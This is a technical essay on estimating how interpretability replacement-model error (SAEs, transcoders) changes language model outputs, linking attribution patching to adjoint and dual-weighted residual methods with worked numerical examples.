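# Gradient-based estimates of how interpretability replacement-model error affects model outputs

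## Replacement models and the error they leave

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms a person can follow. Much of the recent work on language models relies on replacement models, which are copies of a network in which researchers have swapped some parts for approximations that are easier to interpret. Each approximation outputs a somewhat different list of numbers from the part it replaces, and the difference is the reconstruction error. Gradient-based estimates predict how much this error affects the network's output. They need one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses to find how each weight affects the loss, so they take far less compute than rerunning the network once for every error.

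### Sparse stand-ins for parts of a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream. The stream then passes through a stack of layers (36 in the open model Qwen3-8B), and each layer adds to it in two steps. First, an attention step copies information between token positions, in proportions called the attention pattern. Then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, passes the vector at each position separately through a wide row of simple nonlinear units, called neurons, and adds the result to the stream. Before each step, the network rescales the vector to a standard size, which is called normalization. After the last layer, a matrix multiplication turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary.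 A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. The intermediate vectors are the network's activations.

Neurons would be the obvious units for an explanation, but a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a different set of units. It is a small network that takes in an activation vector x and outputs an approximation x̂ built from a few learned directions:

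x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

The directions v are the features, each coefficient f measures how strongly a feature is present, and b is a constant vector. There are many more features than the vector has dimensions, but on any one token nearly all the coefficients are zero. Training pushes down the squared distance between x and x̂ and, at the same time, the number or total size of the nonzero coefficients. The two aims conflict, so some distance remains. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the original activation as

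x = x̂ + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error. The equation holds by definition: a network that runs on x̂ + ε is simply the original network. Deleting the error changes the activation by δ = −ε.

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point. To describe a computation, researchers use a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) provides transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, along with skip transcoders, which add a linear map from input to output. For a transcoder, x in the equation above is the MLP's true output and x̂ is the prediction.

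In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used CLTs to replace all of a model's MLPs at once. The predicted MLP output at layer 10 is the sum of contributions from features at layers 1 to 10, and the error at layer 10 is the difference between the actual MLP output and that sum.

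Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model to study a single prompt closely. They add each error back as a constant and freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this model behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

### How large the error is

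The error is usually measured by the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared length of ε divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A value of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and a value of one means it is no better than always guessing the mean.

On Pythia-70M, a small open model, the SAEs of Marks and colleagues left 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained. CLTs leave more error because their task is harder. For an 18-layer research model, the largest CLT of Ameisen and colleagues had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalized error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features, 235 of them active.

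Figures published in 2026 for open models are in the same range or somewhat worse. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base with 32,768 features per layer and 360 active per token, and it left 27.07% of the variance unexplained. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report an explained variance of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, leaving roughly 20–30% unexplained. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because the dictionaries differ greatly in size and Zhuo and colleagues, for example, discard tokens with extreme activations before measuring the error.

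Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues fitted a power law in which doubling the number of features lowers the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued well beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary around 75 times as large. Replacement models will therefore probably have substantial error for some time, and people who work with them need a way to find out when it matters.

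### Why the size of the error does not give its effect

Squared error averages over several things that an analyst would like to keep separate, including layer depth. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base the same number of active features, the unexplained variance was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer.

The error also varies between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost everything in their analysis of the scrambled words was error, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. An average of 21.7% over ordinary text does not predict the error on a prompt like that.

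The average over directions is the least visible of these, and it can be badly misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous values dominate the activations, so nearly all the variance lies along a single direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If one direction holds about 99.9% of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, a large failure everywhere else barely changes the total. But in several public sets of SAEs, including Llama Scope and the first Gemma Scope, Delisle and Tan found the two measures within about 5% of each other.

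Even an accurate measure of the error in every direction would not show how the error affects the output, because the rest of the network depends on some directions much more than on others. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this in two dimensions by constructing two reconstructions of the same data with equal squared error and equally many active features. One reconstruction gets the first coordinate wrong, and the other gets the second wrong. If a later computation uses only the first coordinate, only the first reconstruction damages it.

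An analyst has to choose a quantity of interest, J, which is a single number computed from the model's output. For the prompt "The teacher", Marks and colleagues define J as the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is", which measures the model's preference for the plural verb. The same ε can change this J substantially and leave another, such as the preference between two adjectives, unchanged.

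The direct way to measure the effect on J is an intervention, in which the researcher overwrites one activation, recomputes everything downstream, and compares the new J with the old one. McDougall and colleagues use a version of this to check their SAEs. They replace the activation with its reconstruction and record the "delta loss", the rise in the model's average prediction loss. Their other main measure of fidelity is the fraction of variance unexplained, which, as they note, does not account for the causal effect of the error. This fraction was roughly comparable for SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but the delta loss was consistently higher on the residual stream. Scale may explain part of this difference, since the residual stream accumulates the contributions of all earlier layers and the same fraction of it can be a longer vector.

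Experiments that hold the length fixed avoid that problem. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors raise the loss more than random perturbations of the same length (described in Engels et al., 2024, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*). In two follow-up studies, the gap vanished when the researchers compared SAE errors with a different kind of random perturbation. It is therefore unclear whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. Length is still an inadequate measure of harm, because perturbations of the same length had different effects depending on their direction.

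Larger reconstruction errors can also do less damage to the outputs. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most strongly active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B, then applied a learned linear correction. This left much more variance unexplained than a transcoder did, but it kept the model's output probabilities closer to the original, as measured by KL divergence. The comparison slightly favors the neurons, because the correction was trained partly on KL divergence. Still, the result would be hard to explain if squared error tracked the effect on outputs.

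Interventions give exact answers, but each error needs its own rerun of the model. A 100-token prompt in a 36-layer model has 3,600 MLP errors, so measuring the effect of each one takes 3,600 reruns. The alternative is to use the gradient of J with respect to an activation, a vector that gives the rate at which J changes with each coordinate of the activation. One backward pass computes this gradient at every layer and position, and its dot product with a proposed change in the activation is a linear estimate of the change in J.

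### Four questions about the same error

"How much does the error matter?" can mean at least four things, and a good answer to one may answer the others poorly.

**Deletion.** The researcher removes the error at one site (one component at one layer and token position) and keeps the rest of the original network, so downstream attention and MLPs respond to the change as they normally would. The exact deletion effect is J with x̂ in place of x, minus J with x. The delta loss also measures deletion, but it removes the errors at all positions in the text and averages over many texts.

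**Swapping** replaces ε with ε′, the error at the same site on another prompt, and leaves the features unchanged. Marks and colleagues pair "The teacher" with "The teachers", which differ only in grammatical number. Any part of the error that is the same on both prompts cancels. An error that is vital to the model's functioning could therefore have a swap effect of exactly zero, because it carries no information about grammatical number. A related method sets the error to its average over a dataset, which is how Marks and colleagues remove components from the model when they test an explanation. Doing this to the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, while doing it to the MLP and attention errors was less disruptive. We can't infer from either result what setting the errors to zero would have done.

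**Full replacement.** If the stand-ins are used at every layer at once, their errors change. The stand-in at layer 10 receives an input altered by nine earlier errors, perhaps one unlike anything in its training data, and it makes a different error from the one it made inside the original network. The summed effects of 36 single deletions therefore need not predict the outcome. Ameisen and colleagues found that when their 18-layer model ran this way with the best CLT, its most likely next token matched the original model's for half of their test prompts.

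An attribution graph maps how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the output, with an error node for each site where the reconstruction is inexact. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that travels from the prompt's tokens through features alone. Zhuo and colleagues measured 0.617 for their CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, so errors supplied about 38% of the influence. This share is a proportion, so it gives neither the direction of the errors' effect on J nor its size in units of J. The calculation takes the absolute value of every contribution, so two errors that change J by equal amounts in opposite directions both count in full, even though deleting both might leave J unchanged.

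These measures do not always improve together. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, fine-tuned transcoders on GPT-2 so that the fully replaced model would imitate the original's outputs. This brought the outputs closer but did not improve the replacement score. Skip transcoders reconstructed the activations better than ordinary ones at the same sparsity, but they did not improve the replacement score either. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, the CLT with the worst reconstruction of four, at 32.17% unexplained, had the second-best replacement score. They attributed this to its larger number of active features, which gave influence more routes that avoid the error nodes.

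Multiplying the gradient at a site in the original network by −ε gives an estimate of the effect of deleting the error there, and multiplying it by ε′ − ε gives an estimate of the effect of swapping the error for ε′. One such product is not enough for full replacement, which changes the errors themselves, or for an influence share, which is not a change in J.

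## Backpropagation as an adjoint method for weighting errors

Numerical analysts faced a similar problem decades ago. A simulation of air flowing over a wing is slightly wrong at every point, but an engineer may want only one number from it, such as the lift. The adjoint method weights each small error by the rate at which that number changes as the error grows. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in the backward pass, is the same method applied to a neural network. Numerical analysis can therefore provide both a derivation of the gradient-weighted error estimate and a formula for what the estimate leaves out.

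### Weighting errors in a linear system

The simplest case is a system of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is an invertible square matrix and the quantity of interest is J = g·x for a fixed vector g. Suppose an analyst has only an approximate solution x̂. The error x − x̂ is unknown because x is unknown, but the analyst can easily compute the residual r = b − Ax̂, which gives how far x̂ is from satisfying each equation. Since b = Ax, the residual equals A(x − x̂).

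The analyst now solves a second system, Aᵀλ = g, in which Aᵀ is the transpose of A (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged). Its solution λ is the adjoint, and it turns the residual into the error in J:

J(x) − J(x̂) = g·(x − x̂) = (Aᵀλ)·(x − x̂) = λ·A(x − x̂) = λ·r

The third step uses the rule that moving a matrix from one side of a dot product to the other transposes it. None of the steps assumes that the error is small, so the result is exact for a linear system.

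For example, the equations x₁ = 2 and x₂ − 3x₁ = 0 have the solution (2, 6). If J = x₂, the adjoint equations are λ₂ = 1 and λ₁ − 3λ₂ = 0, which give λ = (3, 1). If the approximate solution is (1.9, 6.2), the residual is (0.1, −0.5), and λ·r = 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. This matches the true difference in J, 6 − 6.2. The residual in the first equation is a fifth the size of the residual in the second, but it has three times the weight because the second equation triples x₁.

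The adjoint depends on A and g, but not on b or x̂, so one solution covers any number of residuals. Vella and Prudhomme (2026), in *Accelerated estimation of quantities of interest via adjoint-based model reduction*, use the same independence for structures that engineers must test under many loads. They build an approximation of the adjoint that takes little computation and multiply it by each load, without solving for the structure's full response.

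### The same calculation in a layered network

A neural network is also a system of equations, one for each layer, but the equations are nonlinear. Let h₀ be the input, let fₗ be the function that layer l computes, and let J depend on the final activation hₙ. In a transformer, hₗ can stand for the residual streams at all token positions, stacked into one long vector. Now add a small fixed vector rₗ to the output of each layer:

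hₗ₊₁ = fₗ(hₗ) + rₗ

Deleting a reconstruction error has this form. If a transcoder's prediction replaces an MLP's true output, the layer adds x̂ to the residual stream instead of x, so rₗ = x̂ − x = −ε. The same holds for an SAE that replaces the residual stream itself with a reconstruction. This assumes that the error is fixed, and a later section covers errors that change with the replacement's input.

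To find how J responds to these vectors, form the Lagrangian, a function that combines J with the network's equations:

ℒ = J(hₙ) − Σ λₗ₊₁·(hₗ₊₁ − fₗ(hₗ) − rₗ)

When the activations obey the equations, every bracket is zero, so ℒ equals J for any choice of the vectors λ. A change in rₗ affects ℒ directly, at the rate λₗ₊₁, and indirectly, by altering all the later activations. We can choose λ so that the derivative of ℒ with respect to every activation is zero, which removes the indirect effect to first order.

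The final activation appears in J and in the last bracket, which gives λₙ = ∇J(hₙ), the gradient of J at the output. Each earlier activation hₗ appears in two brackets, once as the output of a layer and once as the input to the next. Setting its derivative to zero gives

λₗ = (∂fₗ/∂hₗ)ᵀ λₗ₊₁

where ∂fₗ/∂hₗ is the Jacobian, a matrix that holds the rate of change of each output of the layer with respect to each input. Only the direct effects remain, and they add up to

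ΔJ ≈ Σ λₗ₊₁·rₗ

A two-layer example with one number per layer illustrates the formula. The first layer triples its input and the second squares it, with h₀ = 1 and J = h₂, so the activations are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 9. The backward pass gives λ₂ = 1 and λ₁ = 2 × 3 = 6. Adding errors of r₀ = 0.1 to the first layer's output and r₁ = −0.5 to the second's should then change J by about 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Running the layers with these errors gives J = 3.1² − 0.5 = 9.11, a true change of 0.11. The 0.01 difference is r₀², a second-order term from the squaring layer that the linear formula leaves out.

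### Why this is backpropagation

Backpropagation uses this recursion for λ, and *Mates of Costate* (Recht, 2016) derives it from the same Lagrangian. The forward pass satisfies the constraints, and the backward pass solves for the multipliers. Training then multiplies each layer's adjoint by the layer's derivative with respect to its weights. An error estimate uses the same adjoints but multiplies them by the errors instead.

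In *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Propagation* (1988), Le Cun derived backpropagation using a Lagrangian and noted that control theorists would call the backpropagated vector the co-state or adjoint state. Dreyfus (1990), in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, treated training a network as a standard problem in optimal control, the study of how best to steer a system over time. Kelley and Bryson had published gradient formulas for such problems in 1960 and 1962. Backpropagation also has roots in numerical analysis, which Werbos (1988) emphasized in *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model* when summarizing a general form of the method from 1974.

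Backpropagation takes the form Aᵀλ = g when the adjoints of all layers are stacked into one vector λ. Boughammoura (2026), in *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System*, writes the backward pass as the linear system (I − B)λ = G. The vector G is zero except in the last layer, where it holds the gradient of J. The matrix B carries each layer's adjoint back to the layer before, and I − B corresponds to Aᵀ. Because the network has finitely many layers, applying B repeatedly eventually gives zero. The system is triangular, so the usual way to solve it is to find the last unknown, substitute it into the equation above, and continue upwards. In the two-equation example, this meant finding λ₂ before λ₁, and in a network it is the layer-by-layer recursion.

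*Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) points out that the adjoint system is linear even when the original system is nonlinear. The backward pass through a transformer's attention and MLPs therefore consists of matrix multiplications and needs no iterative solver. The network's nonlinearity enters through the Jacobians, which depend on the activations. Each new prompt changes the activations and so needs a new backward pass, whereas one adjoint works for every load in Vella and Prudhomme's structures. A different J also needs its own backward pass.

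Skip connections change the form of the recursion slightly. A transformer layer adds its result to the stream, so fₗ(h) = h + m(h) for some function m, and the recursion becomes

λₗ = λₗ₊₁ + (∂m/∂h)ᵀ λₗ₊₁

*Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity for neural ODEs* (Hintermüller, Hinze and Korolev, 2026) gives the adjoint of a residual network in this form. The first term covers an error that passes directly along the residual stream to the next layer, and the second covers the layer's response to that error. An error made early in the network can therefore reach J by many routes. λ adds up the signed effects of all these routes, so effects in opposite directions cancel.

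It is also possible to work forwards, pushing each error through the later layers one Jacobian at a time. *Linear Range in Gradient Descent* makes the comparison explicit: this 2019 paper shows that the forward and backward formulas are equivalent. For a network with three layers and Jacobians F₁ and F₂ after the first, both compute

g·(F₂F₁r₀ + F₂r₁ + r₂)

where g is the gradient of J at the output. The difference lies in the order of the multiplications. Starting from the right, an analyst who wants the separate effect of each error has to push each one forward on its own. Starting from the left, the products of g with the Jacobians come out once and serve every error. For the 3,600 MLP errors of the earlier example, the choice is between 3,600 forward calculations and one backward pass followed by 3,600 dot products. The backward pass itself is cheap. As Tao, Tong and Tan (2026), in *Learning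 to Optimize by Differentiable Programming*, explain, its cost is comparable to that of a single forward run.

### Dual-weighted residuals

Becker and Rannacher developed the adjoint identity into a practical method for differential equations, set out in *An optimal control approach to a posteriori error estimation* (2001). They worked with the finite element method, which divides a region into small cells and builds an approximate solution from simple functions on those cells. Most earlier work had measured the error by a global norm, a single number for its size over the whole region. These estimates depended on constants that were usually unknown, and in most applications they gave no useful bound on the error in the quantities engineers wanted. The fraction of variance unexplained has the same weakness as a guide to error in a model's outputs.

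Becker and Rannacher replaced the unknown constants with weights computed by approximately solving an adjoint problem for the quantity of interest. Each cell's residual multiplied by its weight estimates how much that cell contributes to the error in J. They called this the dual-weighted residual method ("dual" means adjoint) and demonstrated it on problems including fluid flow, chemical reactions and the deformation of solids.

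Finite element methods state an equation by testing it. A function u is a solution if some expression A(u)(v) is zero for every test function v. For an approximation ũ, the residual is ρ(ũ)(v) = −A(ũ)(v). In the linear system above, a test vector v selects a weighted combination of the equations, and the residual is v·(b − Ax̂). If both the equation and J are linear, then

J(u) − J(ũ) = ρ(ũ)(z)

where z is the adjoint. As Govoeyi and Richter (2026), in *Goal oriented error estimation for adaptive sampling of PINNS*, stress, this identity holds for any approximation, regardless of how someone obtained it.

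Nonlinear problems leave a remainder. Roth, Schröder and Wick (2021), in *Neural network guided adjoint computations in dual weighted residual error estimation*, give the general theorem for an approximate solution ũ and an approximate adjoint z̃:

J(u) − J(ũ) = ρ(ũ)(z̃) + ½ρ(ũ)(z − z̃) + ½ρ\*(ũ, z̃)(u − ũ) + R

Here ρ\* is the residual of the adjoint equation, which measures how far z̃ is from the correct adjoint at ũ. Every term in R contains a product of three errors in u or z, so R is cubic in the errors, and halving them all reduces R to about an eighth.

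Many practitioners use a shorter version, ρ(ũ)(z − z̃), which drops the adjoint residual and leaves a quadratic remainder that falls to about a quarter when the errors halve. This saves computation because it doesn't require a more accurate approximation to u. Chakraborty, Wick and colleagues (2021), in *Multigoal-Oriented Dual-Weighted-Residual Error Estimation Using Deep Neural Networks*, note that the shorter version is still common for mildly nonlinear problems such as the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Roth and colleagues agree that it gives excellent values for such problems, but warn that some more strongly nonlinear problems need the full formula. The gradient-weighted estimate −λ·ε resembles the shorter version because it uses one adjoint and has a quadratic remainder.

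Other numerical analysts used the adjoint to correct the computed answer as well as to estimate its error. *Adjoint methods for PDEs* (Giles and Süli, 2002) surveys both uses. If λ·r is a good estimate of the error in J, adding it to the computed J gives a more accurate value without solving the original problem again. Giles had also worked on this correction with Niles Pierce.

Most of this literature concerns discretization error, which comes from dividing a continuous problem into finite pieces. A replacement model's error comes instead from swapping a component for a simpler imitation, as when an engineer replaces a detailed model of turbulence with a crude one. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) describes how residuals and adjoints can also estimate the effect of this kind of error and identify the parts of a model that contribute most, although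 the method is better established for discretization error.

### Averaging two gradients

The factor of one half in the full theorem has a simple origin, which leads to a better estimate for networks. The change in a function between two points is the integral of its derivative along the line between them. The trapezoidal rule approximates an integral by averaging the values at the two ends. Krishnanunni, Scott and Bui-Thanh (2026), in *An optimal control approach for neural network architecture adaptation*, use this argument to estimate how much the loss would fall if a network's weights could vary continuously with depth. One of their endpoints is an optimum, where the derivative of the Lagrangian is zero, so the average is half the derivative at the other end. The remainder is the error of the trapezoidal rule. (They define the adjoint with the opposite sign, a difference to watch for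 when comparing formulas.)

For a reconstruction error at one site, neither end is an optimum, and both gradients have to stay. Write λ(y) for the gradient of J at the site when the activation there is y. The exact deletion effect is

J(x̂) − J(x) = −∫₀¹ λ(x − sε)·ε ds

As s runs from 0 to 1, the activation moves in a straight line from x to x̂. The gradient-weighted estimate assumes that the gradient keeps its starting value the whole way. The trapezoidal rule gives

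ΔJ ≈ −½[λ(x) + λ(x̂)]·ε

This is the network version of the full dual-weighted formula, and it follows directly from the theorem. Backpropagation through the altered network gives the correct adjoint for that network, so the adjoint residual ρ\* is zero. The other terms combine into ½ρ(ũ)(z + z̃), the residual weighted by the average of the two adjoints.

If φ(s) is the value of J at x − sε, the linear estimate omits the term φ″/2, evaluated at some point on the line. The averaged estimate omits −φ‴/12, also evaluated at some point on the line. The averaged estimate is exact when J is quadratic along the line, because φ‴ is then zero.

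However, computing λ(x̂) requires a forward pass with the reconstruction in place. That pass already gives J(x̂), so subtraction gives the exact deletion effect, and averaging saves no computation for a single site.

Averaging adjoints from two backward passes is more useful for dividing up a joint effect. If the analyst deletes the errors at every site at once, treating them as fixed vectors, the rerun gives the total change in J but not each site's contribution. One backward pass through the original network and one through the altered network give two adjoints per site, λ and λ̃. Site l is then assigned ½(λₗ₊₁ + λ̃ₗ₊₁)·rₗ, and these shares sum to the total with a discrepancy that is only cubic in the size of the errors. In the chain that triples and then squares, λ₁ was 6 originally and is 6.2 with the errors in place. The average, 6.1, gives the first error a contribution of 0.61. The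 second contributes −0.5, and the sum is the true change, 0.11. A share can differ from the effect of deleting that error alone, because part of it can come from the error's interaction with the others.

### A worked example

Let the activation at one site have two coordinates, and let the rest of the network compute

J = 0.1x₁ + x₂²

The true activation is x = (3, 1) and its reconstruction is x̂ = (2.8, 1.3), so the error is ε = (0.2, −0.3). The original output is J = 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. Replacing x with x̂ gives J = 0.28 + 1.69 = 1.97, so deleting the error raises J by 0.67.

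The gradient of J is (0.1, 2x₂). At x it equals (0.1, 2), and the linear estimate is

−λ·ε = −(0.1 × 0.2 + 2 × (−0.3)) = −0.02 + 0.60 = 0.58

| Where the gradient comes from | Gradient | Estimated change in J |
|---|---|---|
| x, the true activation | (0.1, 2.0) | 0.58 |
| x̂, the reconstruction | (0.1, 2.6) | 0.76 |
| Average of the two | (0.1, 2.3) | 0.67 |

The linear estimate is 0.09 too low, which is the square of the 0.3 error in x₂, because it uses only the gradient at x, and the gradient with respect to x₂ grows from x to x̂. Using the gradient at x̂ instead would make the estimate too high by the same amount, so averaging the two gradients gives the exact error. Numerical analysts call the ratio of estimated to true error the effectivity index, which here is 0.58/0.67, or about 0.87.

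Halving the error moves the reconstruction to (2.9, 1.15). The linear estimate becomes 0.29 and the true change becomes 0.3125. The gap between them falls from 0.09 to 0.0225, a quarter of what it was, because the remainder is quadratic in the error.

The averaged estimate is exact only because J has no terms above degree two. If we replace x₂² with x₂³, using the original reconstruction, the true change is 1.177. The linear estimate is 0.88, about 25% too low, and the averaged estimate is 1.1905, about 1% too high.

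Length alone would be a poor guide to an error's effect on J. In the squared version, a change of (1, 0) in the activation is nearly three times as long as ε but moves J by only 0.1, less than a sixth of the effect of deleting ε. Training an autoencoder to reduce squared error would penalize the longer error almost eight times as much.

### Where the analogy breaks

In a simulation, the exact solution is unknown. Roth and colleagues observe that the ideal form of their estimator is exact up to the remainder but can't be computed, because it contains the exact u and z. In practice they substitute more accurate approximations, which adds further error. An interpretability researcher, however, can run the original network, so x, ε and λ are all available to within rounding. The correction that Giles and Süli describe would be pointless here, because it would only approximate an output that the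 first forward pass has already produced.

The estimate is still useful because it saves reruns. Since the original network is available, a researcher can also rerun the model for any particular error and see how far off the estimate was, a check that simulation rarely permits. Without such a check, the estimate offers no guarantee. Even in its original setting, the dual-weighted residual is, as Govoeyi and Richter put it, a computable approximation to the error and not a strict bound.

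Finite element users face another difficulty that does not arise with replacement models. A standard finite element method searches a limited family of functions and picks the one whose residual is zero against every test function in that family, a property called Galerkin orthogonality. If the user approximates the adjoint with functions from the same family, the weighted residual, and therefore the estimated error, is zero however bad the solution is. The usual remedy is to compute the adjoint in a richer family, for example on a finer mesh. Govoeyi and Richter note that estimating the error can then take more work than solving the original problem.

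Backpropagation does not need a richer space, because it computes λ in every coordinate of the activation, including those that the sparse features capture badly. Something like the finite element trap would appear only under artificial conditions. Suppose x̂ were the least-squares fit to x using the active features, so that ε was perpendicular to all of their directions. An analyst who then kept only the part of λ along those directions would estimate zero for any error.

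The remainder is harder to reduce for replacement models than for finite element methods. A finite element user can usually refine the mesh until the linear estimate is accurate, because the remainder shrinks faster than the estimate as the error shrinks. Replacement models improve much more slowly. Under the power law that Zhuo and colleagues fitted, doubling the number of features shortens the typical error by about 6%. If the error shrank equally in all directions, the quadratic remainder would fall by only about 6% relative to the linear estimate. The accuracy of the linear estimate therefore depends on the network's curvature at the error sizes that current replacement models produce.

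The rates also depend on smoothness, because the theorem that Roth and colleagues use requires three continuous derivatives. Networks built with GELU, a smooth activation function, meet this condition where their other operations are smooth. ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, has a kink at zero. If deleting an error changes the sign of a neuron's input, the gradient jumps partway along the line from x to x̂, and the quadratic and cubic rates no longer apply.

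## Estimating the output effect of sparse autoencoder error by attribution patching

Interpretability researchers usually derive estimates like −λ·ε from a first-order Taylor expansion and call the method attribution patching. Neel Nanda proposed it as a fast substitute for rerunning a model. Early work applied it to whole components, such as MLP outputs and neurons. Marks and colleagues applied it to SAE features and errors.

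### The calculation step by step

Suppose an analyst has an SAE for the residual stream at every layer and wants to know which errors matter on one prompt.

1. Run the model on the prompt and save J, along with the activation x at every layer and token.
2. Pass each x through the SAE for its layer. The encoder gives the feature coefficients f, the decoder turns them into x̂, and the error is ε = x − x̂.
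3. Set each activation in the model to x̂ + ε. The numbers stay the same, so J should too, but the calculation now contains the features and the error as separate terms.
4. Backpropagate J and save the gradient λ at every layer and token.
5. Compute −λ·ε at every layer and token.

The result is a grid of signed numbers in units of J. If J is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", an entry of −0.3 means that deleting the error at that site would lower J by an estimated 0.3, making "are" less likely relative to "is". An entry near zero can mean that the error is small, that J barely depends on the activation there, or that the error is nearly perpendicular to λ.

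An analyst who only wants the errors can skip step 3. Because x = x̂ + ε, a small change in ε changes x by the same amount, so the gradient with respect to ε is just λ. The gradient with respect to the coefficient of a feature v is λ·v. The analyst can therefore backpropagate through the unmodified model and run the SAEs separately. Marks and colleagues mention this option but build the SAEs into the model instead.

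### Adding the error back without corrupting the gradients

Building the SAEs into the model allows two mistakes that leave the forward pass unchanged. A one-dimensional example shows both. Let x = 3 and J = x², so λ = 6. The SAE has one feature with direction 1 and coefficient f = 0.9x + 0.1 = 2.8, which leaves an error of 0.2. The reconstruction is f, so the correct gradient with respect to f is also 6.

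Marks and colleagues use a stop-gradient, which treats ε as a constant during the backward pass. Without it, if the code computes ε as x − x̂ and adds it to x̂, a rise of 0.1 in f raises x̂ by 0.1 and lowers ε by 0.1, so their sum stays at 3. The gradient with respect to f is then zero, and every feature looks irrelevant.

The stop-gradient removes the influence that earlier layers have on J through ε. Only their influence through the SAE remains, and the SAE multiplies changes in x by 0.9, so the gradient they receive is 5.4 instead of 6. In a model with an SAE at every layer, the gradient for an error at layer 3 would pass through all the later SAEs and lose the contribution through the error term at each one. Marks and colleagues therefore add a pass-through gradient, which copies the gradient from just after the SAE to just before it during the backward pass.

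*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) uses a variant that sets the activation to x + x̂ − x̂, with a stop-gradient on the last term only. The feature gradients are correct, but earlier layers receive gradients through both x and x̂. This doesn't affect the paper's feature analysis, which uses a single SAE in each model. With several SAEs, it would inflate the estimates for errors in earlier layers.

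| How the code rebuilds x | Gradient for f | Gradient for earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| x̂ + ε, no stop-gradient | 0 | 6 |
| x̂ + ε, stop-gradient on ε | 6 | 5.4 |
| The same, with a pass-through gradient | 6 | 6 |
| x + x̂ − x̂, stop-gradient on the last term | 6 | 11.4 |

The correct value in both columns is 6. The third method gives a deletion estimate of −6 × 0.2 = −1.2, and the true change is 2.8² − 3² = −1.16.

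### Deleting the error or swapping it

The steps above estimate the effect of deleting the error ε. To estimate the effect of replacing it with the error from a matched prompt, the analyst also runs that prompt, saves its error ε′ at the same position, and computes λ·(ε′ − ε) using the gradient λ from the original prompt.

The two estimates can be very different. In the two-coordinate example of the previous section, the gradient was (0.1, 2), the error was (0.2, −0.3), and the deletion estimate was 0.58. If the error on the matched prompt is (0.25, −0.28), the difference between the errors is (0.05, 0.02), and the swap estimate is only 0.045 because almost all of the error's contribution to J is common to both prompts.

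A swap is suited to studying how a model distinguishes two prompts, such as how it detects a plural subject, while deletion is suited to studying how far to trust an SAE on one prompt. Marks and colleagues use swaps for subject–verb agreement. For text with no natural counterpart, such as professional biographies, they set nodes to zero, which deletes the error if the node is an error node.

Swaps also do not measure the effect of any error before the first word that differs between the prompts. This kind of language model processes text from left to right, so its activations and errors up to that word are the same on both prompts.

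The baseline also affects how accurate the linear estimate is likely to be, because curvature can cause more error when the activation moves farther. Deletion moves the activation by the full length of ε. A swap moves it much less if the two errors are similar, or about 1.4 times as far if they are equally long and unrelated. A good result for swaps between nearly identical sentences may therefore not hold for deletion. This limits both accuracy checks described below, because their data consist of such sentence pairs.

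### What the estimate costs

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so on a 50-token prompt its residual stream has 26 × 50 = 1,300 errors. Measuring every deletion effect exactly takes 1,300 reruns, while the gradient method estimates them all with one backward pass. Starting each rerun at the altered layer saves about half the computation on average. Adding SAEs for the attention and MLP outputs raises the number of reruns to 3,900, but the gradient method still needs only one backward pass.

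A swap takes one more forward pass, on the matched prompt, for a total of two forward passes and one backward pass. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same total for scoring every connection between a model's components.

### How accurate it is for SAE errors

Marks and colleagues used the estimate to find sparse feature circuits, which are small sets of features and errors that account for a behavior. They worked with Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. They averaged the estimated effect of each feature and error over many prompts, and kept those whose average exceeded a threshold in absolute value.

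Averaging signed effects can hide an important error. An error that raises J by 0.5 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half gets a score of zero. For text without a fixed template, Marks and colleagues also sum the effects over token positions before averaging, so effects at different positions can also cancel.

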